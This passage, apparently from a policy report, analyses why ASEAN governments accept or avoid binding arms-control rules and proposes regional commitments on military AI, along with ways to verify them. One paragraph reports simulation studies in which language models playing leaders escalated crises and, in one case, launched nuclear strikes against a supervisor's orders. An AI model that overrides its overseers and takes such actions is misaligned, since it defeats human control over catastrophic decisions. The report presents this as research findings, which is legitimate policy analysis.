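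Consensus also fails in much larger bodies than ASEAN. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document in May 2026, for the third time in a row, according to RSIS's *The 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*. Consensus requires every government to accept the outcome, which is far easier to achieve on some subjects than others.

### What members gave up

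How much a rule requires governments to give up explains more of the results. In 1995, no Southeast Asian government had nuclear weapons to give up. In the South China Sea, a strict code would restrict building, drilling and patrols that several governments want to continue.

The lasers and mines fit the same pattern. Most armies kept stocks of mines and had plans that relied on them, whereas hardly any had used blinding lasers and none had built its defences around them. Giving up lasers did involve some loss, since the United States cancelled a programme in 1995 and a Chinese state company was already offering a blinding weapon for export.

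The guidelines for military encounters suggest that rules do not become binding just because they are easy to follow. They contain little beyond ordinary good practice for pilots and captains, yet the defence ministers wrote into the maritime guidelines that they create no international obligation. The Penang statement also left out even promises that would have placed no burden on members.

Governments therefore need a reason to want binding law, even when it would demand little of them. One possible reason is that somebody outside the defence ministries has to rely on the text. A judge who decides whether to hand over a terrorism suspect needs a legal basis, and Article XIII of the 2007 convention allows governments to treat the convention as that basis. Companies that move data across borders want rules that will outlast a change of minister. In 1995, ASEAN wanted legally binding promises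 from the nuclear powers, and it would have been hard to ask for them while offering only a declaration. By contrast, a captain can call another ship on channel 16 without a treaty. This explanation is an inference from the texts, but it fits the encounter guidelines better than an explanation based on how much the rules demand.

Having a lot to give up does not always stop a state from accepting binding rules, either. Thailand joined the mine ban in 1998 and destroyed more than 300,000 mines from its own stockpile, although its borders were unsettled and its army had planned to use the mines. But the ban was a global treaty, and the stigma that campaigners had attached to mines made staying out less attractive.

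A commitment can also become more burdensome after a government has made it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban because they thought they might need mines to stop an invasion. Southeast Asian governments would find it harder to leave the 1995 nuclear treaty, but they accepted its strict exit clause when leaving seemed unlikely.

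Explanations based on how little a rule makes governments give up can easily become circular. If the only evidence that they gave up little is that they accepted the rule, the explanation would fit any outcome. The nuclear case avoids this problem because anyone could see before the signing that the ban would require little of members. Researchers can make the same check for other weapons by looking at what governments own, what they have ordered and what their war plans require.

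### The stake of outside powers

The Protocol to the 1995 treaty is the strongest support for the view that outside powers decide the outcome. ASEAN's own account of the impasse over the Protocol, *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, lists the zone's wide sea area, the passage of nuclear-powered ships, and the ban on firing out of the zone as the three main obstacles. All three concern what foreign navies may do at sea.

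The treaty's supporters saw its wide sea area as an advantage. Acharya and Boutin (1998), in *The Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone Treaty*, welcomed it as an additional constraint on China's use of force over its territorial claims. If they were right about its effect, that would explain why the five powers took so long to decide. In 2016 the powers reaffirmed that they were ready to sign "at the soonest possible time" (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). ASEAN's foreign ministers agreed in July 2023 to explore letting willing powers sign individually, and the leaders set out the same terms in Cebu nearly three years later.

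Latin America had more success. The treaty creating its nuclear-weapon-free zone opened for signature in February 1967, four years after Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico took up the idea together. In 1969 the United Kingdom ratified the protocol that protects the treaty's members, followed by the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1979, according to NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*.

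The Latin American states secured the nuclear powers' signatures by tolerating interpretive declarations, in which those powers stated how they understood their promises. In 2022 the zone's members were still asking for the declarations to be reviewed or withdrawn. ASEAN held out for signatures without reservations and has not obtained any. The comparison favours accepting qualified signatures, but the cases are not fully comparable because the Latin American pledge protects states, whereas ASEAN's also covers a sea where China and the United States might fight each other.

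The influence of outside powers does not explain the terms that ASEAN members set for themselves. Outside powers could not stop the 1995 treaty from binding Southeast Asia, and they took no part when ASEAN's defence ministers wrote the maritime guidelines, which bind nobody. The haze agreement sets no limit on smoke, but outside powers were not the reason. Their interests mostly affect whether they join a text and how strict it becomes if they help to write it.

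Their stake may also explain why regions that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have not written their own. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a global treaty at Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023. The Caribbean Community did the same that September, as did West African governments in Freetown in April 2024.

Latin America wrote a regional treaty on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but a region would gain different things from a treaty on autonomous weapons. The nuclear treaty kept other countries' missiles off members' soil and brought promises from the countries that owned them. A regional ban on autonomous weapons would mostly restrict armies that have few of them, unless it came with a protocol containing similar promises. In 2025, ASEAN's foreign ministers likewise supported a legally binding instrument but left it to a wider dialogue.

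### How easily others can check

The IAEA can measure nuclear material and compare it with a government's records, and it had decades of experience doing so before 1995, which made it easier for ASEAN's governments to accept inspectors. The cyber norms fit this explanation, since nobody can count another government's hacking tools from outside and the norms include no inspection.

Many visible breaches have nevertheless gone without a ruling. China's island building, the smoke from Indonesia's fires and the landmines on the Thai-Cambodian border all left accessible evidence, but the governments had not given anyone the authority to draw a conclusion from it.

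Governments can also agree a treaty without a way to check compliance. The ban on blinding lasers, the counter-terrorism convention and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 all lack inspection systems. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention. Ease of checking is therefore a poor guide to whether governments will accept a binding rule. It matters much more for enforcement, because a government cannot prove a breach that nobody can detect.

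How much governments would have to give up explains the difference between the 1995 treaty and the South China Sea texts better than the other three explanations do, and it also explains the difference between lasers and mines. Consensus makes this matter more, because the government that would lose most can refuse to agree. The interests of outside powers explain the fate of the Protocol, and how easily compliance can be checked affects how far a treaty can go once governments want one.

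### Habits of cooperation, or process without progress

Scholars disagree about whether ASEAN's non-binding texts lead to anything further. In *How Ideas Spread*, the political scientist Acharya argues that Southeast Asian governments adapt foreign ideas to fit what they already believe, rather than adopting them unchanged or rejecting them. He calls this localization. He took the concept from historians who argued that early Southeast Asian rulers sought out Indian ideas of kingship and kept the parts that strengthened their authority.

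Acharya tests this on two proposals of the 1990s. "Cooperative security" began in Cold War Europe as "common security" and called for regular security talks that included rivals. ASEAN adapted it, began formal security talks among its own members and built the ASEAN Regional Forum around its own methods. In 1998 Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, promoted "flexible engagement", which would have let members discuss one another's domestic affairs when the effects crossed borders. The proposal threatened the principle of non-interference and produced only weak instruments.

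Acharya's theory describes the cyber norms well, since ASEAN turned a UN text into voluntary tasks for members' ministries. It explains the 1995 treaty less well, because that treaty lets a majority send foreign inspectors into a member's territory. He could reply that the treaty grew out of the region's own 1971 declaration on neutrality, which was meant to keep outside powers away. That would explain why the ban on nuclear weapons suited the region, but not why members accepted the inspectors.

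In an earlier book, *Constructing a Security Community in Southeast Asia* (2001), Acharya argued that years of meetings could also form habits of restraint and some common identity. The fighting of 2025 counts against this view. Yet Thailand has since accepted the kind of ASEAN observers it kept out in 2011, so habits may change slowly even when they fail to prevent a war.

Jones and Smith (2007), in *Making Process, Not Progress*, judge ASEAN much more harshly. From three case studies of ASEAN as an economic and security community, they conclude that its norms can sustain only limited and bureaucratically rigid dealings between governments. The article appeared in summer 2007, a few months after ASEAN's leaders had signed the counter-terrorism convention and before any member state had ratified it. A reader at the time could reasonably have expected the convention to go unimplemented.

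ASEAN's counter-terrorism convention became law, which is evidence against the view that consensus diplomacy cannot produce binding rules, but what followed partly supports that view. Eurasia Review's *ASEAN Counter-Terrorism Weaknesses* reports that members still tend to prefer bilateral arrangements, and cites a senior ASEAN official as saying that these had always worked best. A government can ratify a regional treaty and still cooperate mainly through bilateral arrangements.

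Jones and Jenne later argued that progress has been lacking because ASEAN's style of cooperation is the product of weak states, whose lack of capacity also limits what they can do together. This explanation fits the cyber norms, where several governments lack trained staff, and probably the haze too. It fits military AI less well, because Singapore, the most capable member, would be among the most reluctant to let inspectors in.

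More recent writing partly supports each side. Huynh and colleagues credit ASEAN with bringing rivals together, including the American and Chinese foreign ministers in Manila in July 2026, but they see a wide gap between reaching consensus and delivering results. China and the Philippines clashed at Second Thomas Shoal the day before those meetings opened, and another standoff followed at Scarborough Shoal the day after China's foreign minister met ASEAN's. The Lowy Institute similarly says that ASEAN's voluntary principles on civilian AI could mature into common norms or, without follow-through, "slip into insignificance".

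Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Acharya explains changes in what ASEAN's institutions do, whereas Jones and Smith ask whether those institutions integrate their members, so a new forum with a new agenda can be a success by his measure and a failure by theirs. The length of the hard cases doesn't settle the disagreement either. Twenty-four years of patience led to a treaty in the nuclear case, but the same length of time has produced only an unfinished draft on the South China Sea. The end of the Cold War probably did more for the nuclear treaty than ASEAN's meetings.

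### What so few cases can show

The 1995 treaty making Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone shows that ASEAN can agree on strict weapons rules by consensus. Thailand's destruction of its landmines shows that a Southeast Asian government can give up a weapon it already owns, and the blinding laser ban shows that a consensus body can forbid a weapon before armies come to depend on it.

Ten commitments are too few to show how likely such outcomes are, or how much each explanation contributes. In 1995 members gave up little, the IAEA could do the checking, and the nuclear powers had no vote on the treaty's text. Because all three conditions favoured a strict treaty, the case cannot show which of them was essential. The ten commitments are also not independent, because the same governments made nearly all of them and often copied earlier wording.

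The table also makes ASEAN look averse to binding law because it covers agreements on weapons, borders and seas. If it had covered trade and crime instead, most of its rows would have been treaties, although few would have scored well on enforcement.

Timing may matter as much as any of the four explanations. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in May 1995, banned blinding lasers that October and opened the nuclear test ban treaty for signature in September 1996. ASEAN's nuclear treaty dates from the same short period, when the major powers were unusually willing to limit weapons. ASEAN has made no treaty on a class of weapons since, and its members' efforts on military AI have all come at a much less favourable time.

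ASEAN's governments have also never jointly accepted outside inspection of weapons they own and want to keep, the commitment that matters most for enforcement. This may be because they would refuse, or because nobody has formally proposed it.

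## Three possible regional commitments on military AI

No ASEAN government is known to have proposed the text of a rule that would bind its own military's use of AI, let alone one that would let outsiders check compliance. Three possible commitments show what such rules would involve: a ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons, a ban on using autonomous weapons against people without human control, and rules for encounters with uncrewed ships and aircraft. Governments may well adopt none of them.

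### Nuclear decisions

The shortest commitment would add a sentence to the 1995 treaty barring any AI system from deciding to use a nuclear weapon in or from the zone. Amending the treaty takes consensus, so all eleven parties would have to agree. They would give up almost nothing, since the treaty already bars them from having or controlling nuclear weapons. The new sentence would affect a Southeast Asian government only if it hosted equipment for another country, such as a ground station that passed targeting data to a foreign submarine, and drafters would have to cover such cases explicitly.

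The concern is with the nuclear-armed states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes American plans to connect nuclear command systems to a network that uses AI to help commanders interpret incoming information. It also cites experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 experiment, all five models tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In 2025, researchers testing twelve newer models saw nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. None of these models was connected to a real arsenal, and better ones have since replaced them, but the results explain why governments want a person to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

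Requiring a person to decide on a launch addresses only part of the danger. A president might have a few minutes to act on a warning from software. If the warning was false and the president ordered a launch, the order would still comply with the rule because a person had made the decision.

The sentence also fits badly with the treaty's existing Protocol, which would commit the five recognised nuclear powers never to use nuclear weapons in the zone. A power that had made that commitment would add little by promising not to let a machine make the decision, and the new wording might imply that use on a human's orders was acceptable. Reopening the text would give China another reason to delay the signature that Malaysia has expected since 2025.

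A separate document would avoid these problems. It could be open to all nine nuclear-armed states, including India, which cannot join the Protocol. It would also require much less of them, because a submarine could still fire out of the zone on a president's order. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024. But the 2026 REAIM summit left out a proposal for a binding agreement on it, so governments that accept the principle may still refuse to sign.

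Outsiders could not tell whether a nuclear-armed state was keeping the promise, because launch procedures are among its most closely guarded secrets. Fact-finding missions under the 1995 treaty can visit only states that are parties to it.

The most likely legal form is therefore a set of national declarations made at ASEAN's invitation. Such declarations can create legal duties. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because it had publicly announced that it would. A government could easily avoid such a duty by wording its declaration as a statement of policy.

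### Autonomous weapons against people

The fullest published case for a regional treaty is the Lowy Institute's *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI*, which Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at Vietnam's Diplomatic Academy, wrote in 2025 after a ceasefire on the Thai-Cambodian border. Ngô fears that in the next clash, detection could lead to detonation in seconds. He also worries that ASEAN's armies will absorb the foreign ideas about when to use force that are built into imported hardware, software and training courses.

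His proposed agreement is modeled on the 1995 treaty. It would ban systems that select and strike people without further oversight, and give a human a veto over any lethal action. Members would notify each other of tests, set up a hotline for incidents, and suspend the riskiest deployments for at least three to five years. The treaty would take effect after a set number of ratifications, and outside powers could be invited to respect it.

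The veto is the weakest part of the proposal. Under a veto, the machine fires unless somebody stops it, and Ngô expects people to have only seconds to do so. Requiring a person to approve each attack would be stricter, and it would be easier to check because approval leaves a record, while a failure to intervene does not.

The nuclear model is also an imperfect fit. The Austrian diplomat Kmentt told the ASEAN Regional Forum in April 2026 that autonomous weapons are not weapons of mass destruction, will be relatively cheap and will spread easily.

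A ban limited to attacks on people would restrict some governments less than a general ban. The Philippines' BrahMos missile homes in on ships, so the ban would not affect it, even though the missile may kill sailors. But an army could avoid the ban by directing a munition at lorries instead of the soldiers riding in them.

An ASEAN weapons treaty could borrow its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the provisional draft of the expert group in Geneva. The draft describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. ASEAN's 2007 counter-terrorism convention borrowed its offences from global treaties in the same way. Governments would first have to check their arsenals, because some existing weapons may already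 fit the definition, as RSIS's *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the Killer Robots Debate* points out.

A ban on autonomous attacks on people would go further than the Geneva draft. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the main global approach as two-tiered, banning some systems and limiting the rest, but governments still disagree about which systems to ban. Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained in August that the Geneva text did not address weapons that target people. The December 2025 draft recommended restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects", but only as one of several measures that states "should" take.

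Thailand and Vietnam would have to limit weapons that their own industries are developing. Singapore, which is short of conscripts, would mainly give up weapons it could acquire later. Myanmar's military would face limits in the war it is now fighting if the treaty covered civil wars, as the Geneva draft does. For that reason alone, a treaty that needed all eleven governments to agree would probably fail. The most likely legal form is a treaty among willing members, perhaps after several years under a political pledge with the same content.

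A breach would be hard to notice. Ngô cites a UN report on Libya, which said Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones may have pursued retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Years later, it is still not publicly known whether those drones chose their own targets.

### Uncrewed ships and aircraft

Abdul Rahman (2025), the Singapore-based researcher who told ASEAN's defence institutes that armies' adoption of AI was unstoppable, argues in *AI in Defence* for starting with practical cooperation. He would begin with exercises under the ADMM-Plus, in which navies could test sea drones and software that predicts a vessel's intentions from its behaviour. The lessons could lead to advance notice of drone deployments near maritime borders and to a regional consensus on the minimum level of human oversight.

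Rules for uncrewed craft could become an annex to the existing encounter guidelines, which rely on someone on board to answer the radio. Each craft would broadcast its identity, and a control station would answer calls on its behalf. If it lost contact with the station, it would have to do something predictable, such as stop or circle. Its owner would report any collision or loss of control to the nearest neighbouring country within a fixed time, using a hotline staffed around the clock by operations rooms.

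The annex could also set a minimum distance, which the present guidelines lack. A captain can judge a safe distance on the spot, but a programmer has to turn that judgement into numbers. Each navy that fields uncrewed craft will therefore choose figures anyway, and it would be safer if its neighbours knew them.

Suppose an Indonesian drone boat loses its link near the Natuna islands and drifts towards a Vietnamese patrol ship. Under the annex, the boat stops, and Indonesia's operations room telephones Vietnam's to explain. The Vietnamese captain doesn't treat the boat as an attacker. He tows it out of the shipping lane and hands it back. Without a rule, he might keep it, as a Chinese navy ship did when it seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines in December 2016. China returned the drone five days later, after a diplomatic protest.

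ASEAN's eleven defence ministers could adopt the annex by consensus, without ratification. It would most likely be a voluntary text, the form the ministers chose in 2019. The ministers would give up some secrecy, because a navy that announces where its drones will fly also reveals what it is watching. The crew of the other ship would notice most breaches and could record them on radar and video.

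Koh, the specialist on Asian navies, warns that measures of this kind have a mixed record in Southeast Asia. Governments comply selectively, sometimes deceive each other, and can drop a non-binding promise when it becomes inconvenient. The annex would have to cover coast guards, or a government could avoid it by assigning its drones to them. It would help least in the South China Sea unless China accepted it, which would require a separate decision by China and ASEAN's ministers.

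| Test | No AI decision on nuclear use | No autonomous attacks on people | Rules for uncrewed craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it law? | Probably not, if it rests on national declarations | Yes, for the states that ratify | No |
| Is it precise? | Partly. It would not cover software that only advises | Partly. Geneva offers a definition, but "human control" needs one too | Yes, if it includes distances and deadlines |
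| Who checks? | Nobody outside each nuclear-armed state | Nobody, unless members agree to share records | The crews who meet the craft |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Whatever the drafters provide. The 1995 treaty offers a procedure | A call on the hotline, and a review if ministers agree to hold one |
| Would the states that matter most accept it? | The United States and China have affirmed the principle | Probably not Myanmar or the major powers | ASEAN's members could. China is uncertain |

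### The software update

The ban on autonomous attacks on people has the most to gain from a control system like the one in the 1995 treaty, but that system depends on inspectors having something to find. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles that looked alike, the SS-20, which the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads and did not have to rely on what the Soviet Union said.

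Suppose three inspectors visit a border base where a neighbour suspects a breach. They find forty loitering munitions, each with a camera, a small computer and an explosive charge. The software asks an operator to confirm every target, and a test flight shows that this works. The next morning a technician loads a new version from a laptop. The munitions' weight, shape and explosive stay the same, but any munition that loses its radio link now attacks anything that resembles a stored image of a soldier.

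The government may not need an update, because one program can contain both modes and let the crew choose from a menu. A crew can also approve every target the computer proposes without looking at the screen, which makes a supervised weapon effectively autonomous. Inspectors would therefore need to know both what the weapon can do and how the crew used it in a particular attack.

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have mostly worked on the training of large general-purpose models in data centres, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names autonomous weapons as a separate target for regulation. Even for data centres, the strictest checks are some way off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers on-site inspection feasible now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It cites a study that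 judged the highest level of auditing, with short-notice visits and hardware that attests to what it is running, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Munitions small enough to fit in a van are also much harder to find than data centres.

Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent of the neutron detector for AI. Researchers can partly reconstruct how a neural network reaches its outputs, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

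### What could be checked instead

Members could start with weapons reviews. The Geneva draft recommends that states repeat the legal review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon finds, selects or attacks targets. The legal reason, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), is that the system in use is no longer the one the lawyers reviewed. Members could exchange a short certificate for each review, with its date and the software version. The certificate would prove that a review took place, but not that it was thorough. The Geneva draft makes even the exchange of review practices voluntary.

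Logs would help more after an attack. A useful log would record who authorised the launch, which software version the weapon ran, and when a person approved the target. The control station would have to store it, because the munition destroys itself. If the log showed that the link had failed a minute before the strike, investigators would know that nobody could have stopped the weapon in that minute, and could then ask whether a person had already chosen the target.

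An army could let outsiders check its logs for tampering without publishing them. A standard hash function turns any file into a short code that changes if even one character of the file is altered. The army could send the codes for its software and each day's logs to a neutral office, which would learn nothing about the contents. If a munition later hit a clinic, investigators could ask for the files and recompute the codes to see whether anyone had edited them. They would still not know whether the munition had run the registered software, unless a memory chip survived in the wreckage.

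Governments do not agree on how much of this to require. Some participants in the Geneva talks complained in early 2026 that language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared from the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In September a delegation was still defending provisions on traceability, according to a United Nations transcript. Traceability means being able to reconstruct what a system did and why, which requires records.

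A more ambitious method would prove which software produced a particular decision. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a mathematical technique that does this for language models and took 803 seconds to verify one output of a model with 13 billion parameters. That is too slow for a drone in flight, but it would be fast enough for an investigator examining a strike a month later, provided the weapon had saved its camera footage.

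Test records are easier to share. UNIDIR's *Verification without a treaty* proposes "demonstrative verification", in which a state takes its own steps to prove compliance instead of waiting for inspectors. Thailand, for instance, could invite Cambodian officers to watch it jam a munition's radio link and show that the weapon breaks off its attack. This would prove only how that munition behaved that day. Software can behave differently during a test, as it did in the millions of diesel cars Volkswagen sold that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted.

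Procurement rules would address the problem earlier. If members agreed on standard contract terms for logs and software changes, a seller that wanted orders from several of them would have reason to accept terms that the smallest buyers could not win alone. An auditor or a parliamentary committee could check the contracts without inspecting the weapons.

Some limits could also be built into hardware, where an inspector can find them. For example, a munition's fuse could be designed to arm only while it receives a coded signal from the operator. But an enemy could then disarm the weapon by jamming the signal, and resistance to jamming is a main reason armies want autonomy. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which both sides have used in Ukraine, avoid jamming and keep a person in control, but the cable limits their range.

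None of these checks would catch a government determined to cheat, but they would make cheating more complicated and give an honest government a way to defend itself against a false accusation. Members might also agree to inspections and never request one. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, and probably none has requested a fact-finding mission under the 1995 treaty.

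### Treaty first or practice first

Abdul Rahman doubts that ASEAN's governments are ready for strict limits. In Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions*, he said that members might add AI guidelines to their military plans, but that it was uncertain whether they would accept restrictions on their strategic options in the South China Sea. He argued that rules work better when the parties to a dispute trust one another, and the long negotiations over the Code suggest that these parties do not. He also thought that one year as ASEAN chair was too short to make much progress on military AI.

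Ngô replies that delay is harmful because, without agreed limits, competition and imported technology will leave software in control by default. The ban on blinding lasers supports his argument, since governments agreed to it before armies had come to rely on the weapon. With each year of exercises, armies also buy more drones and become less willing to give them up.

Others have proposed rules with less attention to the armed forces. Phar Kim Beng, a Malaysian professor, argued in the Malay Mail in May 2026 that ASEAN should write its own principles on military AI through its existing forums. He conceded that enforcement was weak and verification difficult, but thought that even imperfect norms can shape conduct over time. In *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, published in Modern Diplomacy, Kyle Dane Ballogan calls for a binding ASEAN regulation on AI in general that draws on the European Union's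 AI Act, and suggests that Singapore could complete the work the Philippines began. The AI Act is a poor precedent for military AI because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and relies on regulators and courts that ASEAN does not have.

Governments could plan joint exercises and treaty rules to support each other. An army that learned to keep tamper-proof logs for exercises would already know how when a treaty required them. But the exercises alone would not oblige it to keep logs in a war, when they would matter most.

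### Ways around a single objector

A government can object to a treaty's adoption, or it can allow adoption and then not ratify. A ratification threshold helps only with failure to ratify. The thresholds in the 1995 treaty and the counter-terrorism convention kept slow governments from holding up the rest, but every signatory had already accepted the text. A low threshold would not help if Myanmar rejected a treaty on autonomous weapons during negotiations.

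The willing governments could instead negotiate outside ASEAN and leave the treaty open for others to join. The Philippines, which hosted regional talks on autonomous weapons in 2023, is the obvious country to convene them, though it is not clear who would follow. Stop Killer Robots (2021) cited the 1995 treaty that made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone as proof that the region can ban a weapon before it arrives, but all ten states in the region signed that treaty. A group of three or four would not include the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons against people. It could still write a standard contract and a common log format that others might copy.

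The drafters would have to decide whether the rule also applied when members fought non-members. The global mine ban forbids its parties from using mines against anyone. If the Philippines accepted an equally strict rule, it could not use autonomous weapons against Chinese troops even if China used them first. A rule that applied only between members would be easier to sign but would protect far fewer people.

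Members could also join a global treaty together, which needs no ASEAN decision because each government joins for itself. According to Jurist, the new talks in Geneva will not decide until they end in 2028 whether their instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Before the review conference, seven states had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. The chair of the responsible committee then proposed 15 days in each of two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The conference kept the 2028 end date but dropped the commitment to negotiate a treaty.

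The seven ASEAN members outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would have to join it first. A state joins by accepting the convention and at least two of its protocols. This is not a heavy burden for a government that doesn't use blinding lasers, which one of the protocols bans. If all seven joined before the talks end, they would take full part in the decision. A Southeast Asian paper published by Stop Killer Robots suggests an ASEAN caucus on autonomous weapons. Members could use it to defend shared interests, such as access to software records for countries that import their weapons.

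Russia, which maintains that existing law is sufficient, could still block the result in Geneva. The campaign counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding treaty, enough to win a vote in the General Assembly if they all wanted to move the talks there. Governments took that route to the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, which passed with 122 votes, none of them from a nuclear-armed state. Singapore was the only country to abstain.
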